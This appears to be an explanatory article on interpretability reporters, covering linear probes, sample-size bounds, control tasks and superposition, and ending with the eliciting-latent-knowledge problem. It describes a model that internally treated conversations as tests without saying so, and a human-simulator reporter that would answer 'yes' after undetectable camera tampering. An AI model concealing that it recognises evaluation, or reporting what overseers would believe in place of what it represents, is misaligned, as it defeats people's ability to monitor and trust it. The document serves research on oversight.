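# Training a model to report on another network's internal activations

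## What a reporter reads and what it is asked to say

A reporter is a machine-learning model that takes in the internal activity of another neural network and outputs a statement about it. The statement can be a yes or no, or a paragraph of English. Reporters are part of interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. The term "reporter" dates to a 2021 argument by Paul Christiano and colleagues. The first widely used reporters, in the second half of the 2010s, were small classifiers that assigned a single label to each input. Since 2024, researchers have also trained language models to report in sentences.

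Researchers train reporters because a language model's replies don't fully reveal what it computes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe how the AI company Anthropic ran a reporter on its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. They found signs that the model internally represented some conversations as tests without saying so in its replies.

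### The target network

The network under study is the target network. Like any neural network, it is a function with many internal numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training and then stay fixed. When the network processes an input, it computes further numbers, called activations, that differ from input to input.

A language model's input is a text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token position the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Almost all current language models are transformers, which means that they consist of a stack of layers working on a shared running list of numbers, one list per position. Every layer reads the list and adds something to it. This running list is the residual stream, a picture that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Leaving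 out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), write layer ℓ as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where hₗ is the stream after the layer and h′ₗ is the stream after the attention step alone. Attention (Attn) carries information from one position to another, and the MLP, a small network inside the layer, mostly transforms what is already at a position. The stream after layer 20 is therefore the original encoding of the token plus everything that twenty layers have added. Most reporters take their input from here.

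Suppose someone wants to know whether a network represents the false sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true. Attention in these models covers only the current and earlier positions, so the activation at "Sydney" cannot reflect the rest of the sentence. A representation of the whole claim can only appear at the end of the sentence or later. For this reason, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, take activations from near the end of a text when they train a reporter on questions such as "Is this statement true?"

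### The reporter as a function

A reporter can be written as a = r(H, q), where H is the set of activations it receives, q is the question and a is the answer.

The simplest reporter, the linear probe, takes only the activation h as input. It is trained to answer one question, so a second question needs a second probe. The probe computes ŷ = g(w·h + b). It multiplies each entry of h by a learned weight, sums the results, adds a constant b, and applies a fixed function g to turn the total into a label or a probability. For the Sydney sentence, the probe would output "represented as true" if the total were above some threshold.

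At the other end, the reporter is a language model and q is ordinary text. This task is known as LatentQA, and Barez and colleagues describe its training data as triples of an activation, a question and an answer. Karvonen and colleagues use a prompt that contains the layer number, a row of placeholder positions and the question, in that order. Software adds the activations to the reporter's residual stream at the placeholder positions. The reporter usually starts as a copy of the target network, and Barez and colleagues note that this tends to work better than starting from another model. A copy isn't required, though, since *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) presents a single shared reporter that describes activations from models of several families and sizes.

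### How much goes in and how much comes out

Qwen3-8B, a language model whose weights anyone can download, gives a sense of scale, and it is one of the models for which Karvonen and colleagues trained a reporter. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 36 layers and a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens. The configuration file that Qwen published with the weights gives the width, meaning the length of the list at each position, as 4,096, with each number stored in 16 bits. (The same file has a slightly larger vocabulary table, of 151,936 entries, which makes no difference here.)

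| | Count | Size in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Input: one position, one layer | 4,096 numbers | 65,536 |
| Input: one position, all 36 layers | 147,456 numbers | about 2.4 million |
| Input: 1,000-token text, all layers | about 147 million numbers | about 2.4 billion |
| Output: yes or no | 1 label | 1 |
| Output: one token | 1 token | about 17 |
| Output: a short paragraph | 100 tokens | at most about 1,720 |

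The output figures are base-2 logarithms, so a choice among roughly 152,000 tokens equals about 17.2 yes/no choices. Real paragraphs carry much less information than the maximum, because most strings of 100 tokens are gibberish and English is predictable.

The input figures also overstate how much the activations can reveal about the text. A 1,000-token text contains at most about 17,200 bits, and the network computes all 147 million activations from that text and its fixed weights. The activations' 2.4 billion bits therefore can't contain more information about the text than the text itself. But they also include the results of the network's processing. If the network has stored the fact that Canberra is the capital, its activations on the Sydney sentence may reflect that fact, even though the sentence doesn't state it.

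A wide answer is appealing because a paragraph can mention something nobody thought to ask about. But it can also contain a specific claim that is false or that nothing in the activation supports, which is known as confabulation. A paragraph is harder to grade than a yes or no, because the grader first has to know what a good paragraph would have contained.

### Presence, learnability and selection

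Discussions of reporters often conflate three questions: whether the activations contain the information (presence), whether training can find a mapping from activations to answers with the labels available (learnability), and which of the many mappings that fit those labels training found (selection). A truth probe that does no better than guessing might be failing because the information is missing or because it had too few examples. A probe that scores 95 per cent on new statements has found something usable, but the score doesn't show what it is.

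Presence in the strict sense is easy to satisfy. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in a standard transformer two different texts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. For any two texts, the squared distance between their final activations is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It is not zero everywhere, because it is easy to construct weights that separate the two texts. Random initial weights therefore fall outside the zero set with probability one, and Nikolaou and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient-descent training never moves them into it. The theorem does not cover numbers rounded to a few bits, so experiments give better evidence about models as people actually run them. Billions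 of comparisons on six language models found no two texts with the same activation.

So one list of a few thousand numbers contains, in principle, the whole input text, but extracting it is hard. Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers the exact text, but it needs the activations at every position of a layer. It tries vocabulary tokens at the first position until one reproduces the observed activation, fixes that token, and moves to the next position. They offer no efficient method for recovering the text from the last position alone. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise describes recovery as a problem with a single correct answer that is hard to compute.

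If the activations always contain the text, they also contain everything that follows from it, so saying that "the information is in the activations" tells us almost nothing. A more useful measure is usable information, which is how much readers from a chosen family can reduce their uncertainty about a property by looking at the activation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) motivates this idea with encrypted messages, which share a great deal of information with the enemy's plans in the classical sense but are useless to anyone who can't break the cipher. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can hold much total information about a property and still score low on this measure if it encodes the property in a tangled, highly nonlinear form. A language model might extract a lot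 of information from such a representation even though a linear probe would extract little.

That flexibility allows a shortcut called text inversion. A strong enough reporter could recover "Sydney is the capital of Australia" from the activation, use its own training to identify the claim as false, and answer no, without using the target network's own evaluation of it. Barez and colleagues make a related distinction for probes, between a property that the network encodes and one that a powerful probe computes from its input. They add that later layers may never use information that a probe can read, so even a property that the network does encode may not affect its behaviour.

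Whether a reporter can learn its task depends on the training procedure and the labels. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the reporter's answers are from the labels. A linear probe that reads one position at one layer of Qwen3-8B has 4,097 numbers to set, and one that reads that position at all layers has 147,457. This count affects how many examples the probe needs. A language-model reporter has billions of numbers to set, but it starts out able to use language because fine-tuning continues the training of a model that already works.

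Most fine-tuning of reporters changes only a small set of added weights. The method comes from *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation. Where the original model multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₀, the adapted model computes

y = W₀x + BAx

with W₀ frozen and only A and B open to training. A first squeezes x down to r numbers and B expands them again, with r far smaller than the width. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 16, the adapter has 131,072 trainable numbers against almost 16.8 million in the original, less than one per cent. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, the method cut the trainable total by up to 10,000 times. B usually starts at zero, as *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, so the adapter changes nothing at first, and a reporter that began as a copy of the target is still exactly that copy when training begins.

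Labels are the harder constraint, because a person can't look at 4,096 numbers and write "represented as true" the way they can look at a photograph and write "dog". Researchers label the text instead. They label the Sydney sentence "false" because it is false, regardless of how the target network represents it. If the network mistakenly represents the sentence as true, the label is the wrong answer to the question about the network.

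Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as the shared limit of supervised reporters. Researchers can train them only where they can obtain the truth about an activation, so the range of examples is narrow and the method relies heavily on generalisation. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe the general problem using the example of a system that answers questions about weather reports. Its developers see temperature, rainfall and wind, so they can mark answers about those, but they have no measurement of sunshine, so the training signal cannot depend directly on whether the sun was shining.

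The shortage affects testing as much as training. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 post, discusses a reporter that describes a baking recipe as a text about dogs. The researchers think this description is unlikely to be a true account of the computation, but they decline to call it false because they can't rule it out.

Selection concerns whether a reporter generalises, meaning that it does well on examples it did not train on. The usual check is a held-out test, which uses examples set aside from the same source as the training examples. A held-out test gives no assurance about inputs unlike the training examples, which are called out of distribution. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety* that two mechanisms can agree on everything in the training distribution and disagree outside it, so a held-out test drawn from that distribution cannot distinguish them.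 The standard illustration is a game-playing program whose task was to reach a coin, which lay at the far right of every training level. The program learned to move right, and this became apparent only when somebody moved the coin.

A thousand yes/no labels don't fully determine a small linear probe. They supply at most 1,000 bits, while writing down the probe's 4,097 parameters at 16 bits each takes about 65,000. Many parameter settings give nearly the same answers on every input, but some that fit the labels differ on other inputs, and the training procedure determines which of these the probe learns.

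*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) credits Christiano and colleagues with naming two of the candidates for a truth reporter. A direct translator reports what the target network itself represents. A human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the evidence that people can see. Both answer "false" to the Sydney sentence, provided the network and the labellers know their capitals, and they agree wherever the network and the labellers know the same things. They differ on statements that the network gets right and the labellers would get wrong. Labellers can't supply correct labels for those statements, which are also the ones someone would most want to consult a reporter about.

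## Linear probes and the number of examples a wide input needs, 2016 to 2021

Researchers began training linear classifiers on the inner layers of deep networks in 2016. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, credit three groups who had the idea independently, two working on language and one on images. The image group, Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, called their classifiers "probes" and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Their probe is

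f(h) = softmax(Wh + b)

where W has one row of weights, and b one constant, for each possible label. This extends the yes/no probe's single weighted sum to many labels, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities that sum to one. Alain and Bengio adjust W and b until the correct labels get high probability, and they leave the target network's own weights alone. The training problem is convex, meaning that there are no false valleys where the procedure could get stuck, so the outcome doesn't depend on a lucky start.

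On ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 possible labels, a probe on the raw pixels misclassifies 99 per cent of held-out images. The error falls almost steadily with depth, to 94 per cent after the first block of layers and 31 per cent after the last. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so it can't add information about the image, but it can rearrange the information into a form that a weighted sum can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion printed as raw bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information as the picture, but a person couldn't recognise the lion from them quickly enough to escape.

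Wide layers were a problem for linear probes from the start. Some layers of Inception v3, an image classifier, have more than 400,000 activations per image, so a probe with 1,000 outputs would need over 400 million weights. Alain and Bengio kept only 1,000 randomly chosen activations from each layer, partly to save storage and partly because they worried that a probe with so many inputs would overfit, making its score meaningless.

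### When a perfect training score is uninformative

A linear probe that reads one position at one layer of Qwen3-8B has 4,096 inputs. When trained on 1,000 statements labelled true or false, it will almost certainly fit the labels perfectly, even if they are shuffled at random before training.

A straight line can separate three points in a plane in all eight ways of labelling them, as long as the points don't lie on one line. With four points, at least two of the sixteen labellings are impossible. In d dimensions, a linear classifier with a bias (the constant b) can produce every labelling of d + 1 suitably placed points, but never every labelling of d + 2. The maximum, d + 1, is called the VC dimension, after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. For the Qwen probe, which has 4,096 inputs, it is 4,097.

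Above the limit, random labels don't become impossible to fit straight away. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many labellings of N points a linear classifier can produce, provided the points are in general position, which means that no d + 1 of them lie on one flat surface. The count is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Dividing by 2ᴺ, the number of all labellings, gives the chance that a random labelling is separable. At N = 2(d + 1) the bracket contains exactly half of the terms in a symmetric row, so the chance is exactly one half. Six points in a plane, for example, have 64 labellings, and a line can produce 32 of them.

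For the Qwen probe, the halfway point is 8,194 examples. Random labels are separable about 98 per cent of the time with 8,000 examples, but about 1 per cent of the time with 8,400. Joining all 36 layers gives 147,456 inputs and moves the halfway point to 294,914 examples. Below these numbers, a perfect training score is no evidence that the labels are related to the activations.

A held-out test shows whether a probe has only memorised its training examples. In practice, probes often do well on such tests after training on a few hundred examples, far fewer than the classical guarantee requires. That guarantee limits the gap between training error and true error to roughly √((d + 1)/N), leaving out constants and logarithms. Bringing this limit down to ten percentage points would take about 410,000 examples for one layer and almost 15 million for all of them. The guarantee requires so many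 because it covers the worst possible arrangement of points and labels, and real activations are much easier to classify.

### How probes manage with fewer labels

A bound based on the margin, γ, the distance from the separating surface to the nearest example, can improve on the worst case. Let R be the length of the longest activation. The perceptron, an early training rule that corrects the weights after each mistake, makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes on examples that a surface through the origin can separate with margin γ. This bound doesn't depend on the width d, so if the margin is a tenth of R, the rule makes at most 100 mistakes, whether the input comes from one layer or 36. Over a stream of 10,000 examples, that is an average error of at most 1 per cent.

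When activations are nearly perpendicular to each other, as random vectors in many dimensions are, the best margin for N random labels is only about R/√N. The bound then permits N mistakes in N examples. A probe with a wide input can therefore fit random labels, but only with a small margin, while a property that the network represents strongly can have a large one. Weight decay, a form of regularisation that penalises large weights, favours large margins because a probe with small weights can make confident predictions only for examples far from its decision boundary.

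A simpler method doesn't search for weights at all. It averages the activations for the true statements, averages those for the false ones, and uses the difference between the two averages as w. Suppose that both groups are the same size, that their real averages lie a distance Δ apart, and that individual activations scatter around them with a standard deviation of 1 in each of d directions. The expected accuracy is then about

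Φ( Δ² / (2√(Δ² + 4d/N)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z. The term 4d/N comes from errors in the two averages, which add up over all the directions. With Δ = 4, the best possible accuracy is 97.7 per cent.

| Directions with noise | Labelled examples | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 100 | 72% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 92% |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 97% |
| 147,456 | 1,000 | 63% |
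| 100 | 100 | 96% |

With 1,000 examples the method gets 92 per cent right, even though a freely trained probe could fit any labels on that many examples. The fourth row shows how much is lost by joining all 36 layers if the other 35 contribute only noise. If they also contain signal, Δ grows and the loss is smaller. The last row shows the benefit of a low effective dimension. The effective dimension is the number of directions along which the activations vary enough to matter, and it can be far below 4,096 because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

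Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the activations vary most. A researcher can keep the top 50, for example, and train the probe on those, which reduces Cover's halfway point from 8,194 examples to 102. Finding the components requires many activations but no labels, and collecting unlabelled activations takes only computing time. However, the method ranks directions by variation alone, regardless of what the probe is meant to detect, so discarding the lower-ranked directions may remove a property that matters but causes little variation.

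A probe can also read only a few entries of the activation. There are about 2⁹⁸ ways to choose ten entries out of 4,096, so in principle about 98 informative yes/no labels could identify the right ten, and the probe then has only 11 weights to learn. This works only if a few entries contain the property.

### Why a weighted sum can read thousands of features

It might seem that a layer with 4,096 dimensions could represent at most 4,096 separate properties that a linear probe could read. Networks appear to get around this limit through superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as representing more features than there are dimensions. A feature here is something like "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". In the usual model each feature has its own direction wᵢ, and the activation is the sum

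h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i in the current input, and most of the strengths are zero.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the idea with three colours in two dimensions. Red, green and blue point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. If at most two can be present at once, each point corresponds to a single colour, so three features fit into two dimensions. If all three can be present, a dark red falls on the same point as a pale salmon.

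Thousands of directions can fit into 4,096 dimensions with overlaps of about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, between any two. A probe that reads along the direction of feature i picks up fᵢ plus a little of every other active feature. If 100 others are active with strength 1 and their overlaps have random signs, their contributions mostly cancel and typically total about √100/64, or 0.16. That is small next to a signal of 1, so a threshold separates present features from absent ones. If all the overlaps had the same sign, the total would be 1.56 and would exceed the signal.

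Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove two results about a readout that takes one weighted sum per feature, subtracts a threshold and sets negative results to zero. For random combinations of features, the readout can identify all the active ones with high probability when their number is up to the order of d/log n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the total number of features. For it to succeed on every combination, the number of active features must stay near √d or below. Ignoring constants, the limits for a million features in 4,096 dimensions are about 300 and 64 active features.

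Detecting that a feature is present is easier than measuring how strong it is. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two rare features share a single dimension. Any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variation unexplained, while a readout that also sets negative values to zero recovers almost all of it as the features become rarer. These results assume that the directions are known. A probe has to estimate its direction from labels, and other features that happen to occur more often in the true examples than in the false ones will skew that estimate.

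### Wider outputs and longer inputs

A linear map from d inputs to k outputs has k(d + 1) weights. For Qwen3-8B this gives:

| Output | Number of outputs | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 4,097 |
| A grammatical tag | 45 | 184,365 |
| Another activation of the same width | 4,096 | about 16.8 million |
| A score for every entry in the vocabulary table | 151,936 | about 622 million |

The number of examples doesn't always have to grow at the same rate. Each output has its own row of weights, so if every example comes with a value for every output, each row learns from all the examples. This is the situation when a map predicts one activation from another, since the network supplies all 4,096 target values for free. It is different when each example has one correct answer out of many. A million labelled examples spread over 151,936 tokens leave an average of fewer than seven per token,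 and the common tokens take most of them. (Reporters that answer in sentences inherit such a map from the language model they start from.)

A linear map needs fewer parameters if it first reduces the activation to a few numbers and then computes every output from those. Hewitt and Liang tried this on part-of-speech tagging, which means marking each word as a noun, a verb and so on, with 45 possible tags. They used activations from ELMo, a language model released in 2018, before transformers became dominant, with 1,024 numbers per word. Reducing these to ten before choosing a tag lowered accuracy only from 97.2 to 97.0 per cent, so the full map was far larger than the task needed.

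Long texts raise the same problem on the input side. Joining the activations of 1,000 positions at one layer would give a probe about 4.1 million weights, with only one label per text to train them. The usual solution is to apply the same weights at every position and combine the results. A probe that averages over positions still has 4,097 weights, however long the text. A probe can also learn which positions to attend to, and the simplest version needs another 4,096 weights to score the positions. Voita and Titov (2020) trained probes of this kind on phrases of varying length in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*.

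The way a probe's scores at different positions are combined affects its errors. Suppose a probe flags a text whenever any single position scores above a threshold, and each harmless position has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so. If the positions were independent, the probe would flag 63 per cent of harmless 1,000-token texts. Averaging the scores avoids this but can dilute the signal from a property that appears at only a few positions.

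### What a successful probe shows

Hewitt and Liang asked how much of a probe's held-out accuracy comes from the probe itself, since a flexible enough probe with enough data could learn almost any task from an activation that preserves the network's input.

They measured this with a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Grammatical knowledge in the network doesn't help with this task, so a probe can only learn it by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

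| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger network scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 21 points higher on the random one, so it uses most of its extra flexibility to memorise words. Hewitt and Liang found that fewer hidden units, weight decay and fewer training examples could all improve selectivity with little loss of tagging accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, didn't reliably help. Even the linear probe got 71 per cent of the random tags right. This is consistent with Cover's count, because the random tags are assigned to words rather than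 to individual examples, and the same words recur.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. ELMo's second layer gives slightly lower accuracy than its first (96.6 against 97.2 per cent) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut to predict the tag.

Voita and Titov objected that such comparisons depend too much on how one sets up the probe. With a different random start, the ranking of the two layers by accuracy could reverse. They proposed to measure description length, the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits a first small batch of labels without any model. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on that batch, and the sender uses the probe's predictions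 to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next batch | activations, probe trained on earlier batches)

where t₁ is the size of the first batch and K the number of possible labels. A probe that learns quickly compresses most of the data well, and a probe that needs many examples pays for all the early batches it predicted badly. The measure therefore records how many examples it takes to reach a given accuracy as well as the accuracy itself.

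On ELMo's first layer, a second version of the code, which sends the probe's weights explicitly, took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. The accuracies looked much closer, at 97.5 and 91.9 per cent. On the layer below, where ELMo represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, at 96.3 per cent against 93.7, but the description length was still shorter for the real ones, at 163 kilobits against 267. Voita and Titov found that the description-length rankings held across ten probe settings, while accuracy gave the wrong ranking in eight of them.

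Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the premise. If probing is meant to measure how much information an activation contains about a property, they argued, the right quantity is the mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag T, and H(T | R) is what remains after seeing the activation R. Any probe gives an estimate of the remaining uncertainty that is too high, apart from sampling error, and a better probe gives a closer one. So researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however complex. On this view there is no difference between a probe that learned the task and an activation that encodes the answer. Pimentel and colleagues also saw no reason to penalise memorisation, which is a large part of knowing a language.

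But Pimentel and colleagues recognised that, by their own argument, a perfect probe would find exactly as much grammar in activations that preserve the whole text as in the sentences themselves. We would learn about language from it, but nothing about the network. For a more useful measure, they asked how much more a probe can extract from BERT, an early transformer, than from fastText, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers regardless of context. For the grammatical relations between words, BERT's advantage was largest in English, at about 12 per cent of the total uncertainty. For parts of speech, BERT had an advantage in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish the measured difference was minus 4.2 per cent. Perfect probes could not produce a negative value, because BERT's activation determines the word, but real probes have to learn from limited data. Pimentel and colleagues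 concluded that the field needed a definition of how easy information is to extract, but did not offer one.

Usable information, which depends on who is reading, is one such definition. For a family V of allowed predictors, *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* gives the formula

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve with access to X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without it. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information and Pimentel's argument applies in full. If V contains only linear predictors with a fixed spread, usable information equals the fraction of variance explained, up to scale. Processing can increase usable information, as ResNet-50's layers do for a linear probe, but it can never increase mutual information.

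The error in estimating usable information from a limited number of examples can also be bounded. For linear predictors with limited weights, and inputs and outputs of length at most 1, an estimate from 100,000 examples is within about 0.1 nats of the true value with at least 90 per cent probability (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Like the margin bound, this bound doesn't depend on the input's width. It is loose, because the true value can't exceed 0.5 nats under these conditions.

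The definition resolves much of the disagreement by making the answer depend on the choice of probe. A linear probe and a large neural network can give different answers about the same activation, and both can be right. Controls are still needed, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) complicates how to interpret them. Its method, which replaces the separate classifier with a prompt to the language model, reached 74.48 per cent on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's standard, that made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that an activation can contain what a random task needs, such as the identity of the word, so a high control score needn't come from the probe alone.

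Researchers still use control tasks. Barez and colleagues present selectivity as a standard baseline, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to reasoning. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written chain of reasoning will lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control. Their average lead in AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, was 0.263 with Qwen 2.5 7B as the target network and 0.284 with Llama 3.1 8B. Such a control only rules out the shortcut it was designed to test, so the probes may still rely on others.

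None of these measures shows that the target network uses what the probe finds. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on six levels and place a successful probe near the bottom. Claims near the top require an experiment that changes the feature and measures the effect on the network's behaviour.

### Scarce labels and single neurons, 2025 and 2026

If an activation is a sum of a few features out of many, separating the features first and training the probe on those should help. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained without labels, attempts this by rewriting each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. With only a handful of labels, training a probe to select from these features should work better than training it to learn a new direction.

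*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested this under three difficult conditions, varying the training set from 2 to 1,024 examples, the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent, and the share of randomly flipped labels from zero to one half. For each dataset, it compared the best ordinary method with the best method from a larger set that also included sparse-autoencoder probes, choosing both on validation examples. Adding the autoencoder probes did not improve results on average under any of the three conditions. The result for flipped labels is less certain, because the validation labels were corrupted too and might have led to the wrong choice of method. Simple probes seem to get most of the available benefit from the structure of activations already.

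Other researchers went back to studying neurons, the hidden units of a transformer's MLPs. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to how active it is. Many researchers had given up on interpreting neurons individually because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation for this was superposition. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately.

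Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

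If this holds up, a probe could need fewer labels, though a neuron with one main job is useful only if that job matches the property being probed for. Suppose a model has a million neurons and one of them matches the property exactly. By a standard bound, about 170 labelled examples are enough to pick a neuron with at most 10 per cent error, with 95 per cent confidence. If the neurons' descriptions are good enough, a researcher might need no labels at all. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried this by choosing neurons for harmful text from their descriptions and the passages that activate them most. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

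Studies also disagree about how few neurons a model uses at a time. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of a Qwen model, which raised its loss by 2.9 per cent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as the models grew, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. The neurons of all the layers write into the same residual stream and far outnumber its dimensions, so their vectors have to overlap. Even if every neuron were easy to understand, a probe on the residual stream would still have to separate its property from everything else the network has written there.

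## The 2021 argument that correct labels do not select an honest reporter

Larger margins, fewer directions and control tasks help when researchers have too few labels, but not when two reporters agree on every example that anyone can label. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argued in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that this can happen with any number of labels, even if all of them are correct. Training might then produce a reporter that gives false answers about things the target network represents correctly. They wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that works on the theory of AI alignment, and called the problem of avoiding this outcome ELK, after the title.

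### The SmartVault

The running example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors, locks and other machinery. The target network, called the predictor, takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the cameras will show next. A search procedure tries many action sequences on the predictor, and the system carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

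Many of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people have to judge them by the predicted video. A sequence that hangs a picture of the diamond in front of the camera gets as good a rating as one that stops the thief. Installing more cameras makes the video harder to fake, but a powerful enough search might find a sequence that fakes the view from every camera.

However, if the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond after a theft, its internal state must somehow reflect whatever causes that image. Christiano and colleagues propose to read this from the state with a second output head, called the reporter. The original head turns the predictor's internal state into video, and the reporter turns the same state into answers to questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

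The reporter can only learn from questions that people can answer with confidence, so during training a weak AI operates the vault. Its actions are simple enough for people to follow, and any tampering with a sensor is obvious. The hope is that the reporter will still answer honestly when a stronger system operates the vault and people can no longer tell what happened.

### Two ways to compute the same answers

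To see what such a reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor uses a Bayes net. This is a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which, together with the probabilities of each variable's values given the variables that point to it. A variable can be as coarse as "the diamond is in the room" or as fine as the voltage on one wire. The predictor fixes the variables for the earlier video and the actions, computes the probabilities of all the others, and outputs the probabilities for the later video.

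The people who write the labels also reason with a Bayes net, but with different variables. They look at the actions and both parts of the video, infer the values of their own variables, and base their answers on those values.

In the notation used earlier, where H is what the reporter receives and q is the question, the two candidate reporters are

direct translator: r(H, q) = A(T(H), q)

human simulator: r(H, q) = A(I(V(H)), q)

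Both reporters use A to get the answer to q from the human variables, but they fill in those variables differently. One uses T to convert the predictor's variables into human ones. The other uses V to extract only the video and the actions from the predictor's state, then uses I to repeat the inference a person would make from them.

Suppose the human net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net instead has a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever is at that point. T searches the points until it finds the diamond, then checks which of the human net's values covers that point, without using the camera footage. The human simulator ignores the predictor's variables for points in space and works out from the predicted footage where a viewer would think the diamond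 is.

The table gives their answers to "Is the diamond in the room?"

| What happens | What the video shows | Label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it and tapes a crooked photograph over the lens | Diamond, with the edge of the photograph visible | No | No | No |
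| A robber takes it and tampers with the camera undetectably | Diamond | No correct label available | No | Yes |

Both reporters have a loss of zero on the first three rows, so training on those rows does not favor either one. The fourth row would distinguish them, but a person who watched that video would label it "yes".

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* treats the human simulator as one example of a wider class of reporters that work out answers for themselves instead of taking them from the predictor. Reporters that rely on text inversion also belong to this class. A reporter in this class learned to reason by training on questions that people could answer, so it lacks the ability to answer much harder ones, whatever its objective. The paper therefore argues against reading the simulator as a reporter whose objective is to please people.

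### Why more labels don't settle the choice

The sample-size bounds for probes apply to error on new examples from the same source as the training examples. Here both reporters already have zero error on such examples, so no number of additional examples of the kinds in the first three rows would distinguish between them.

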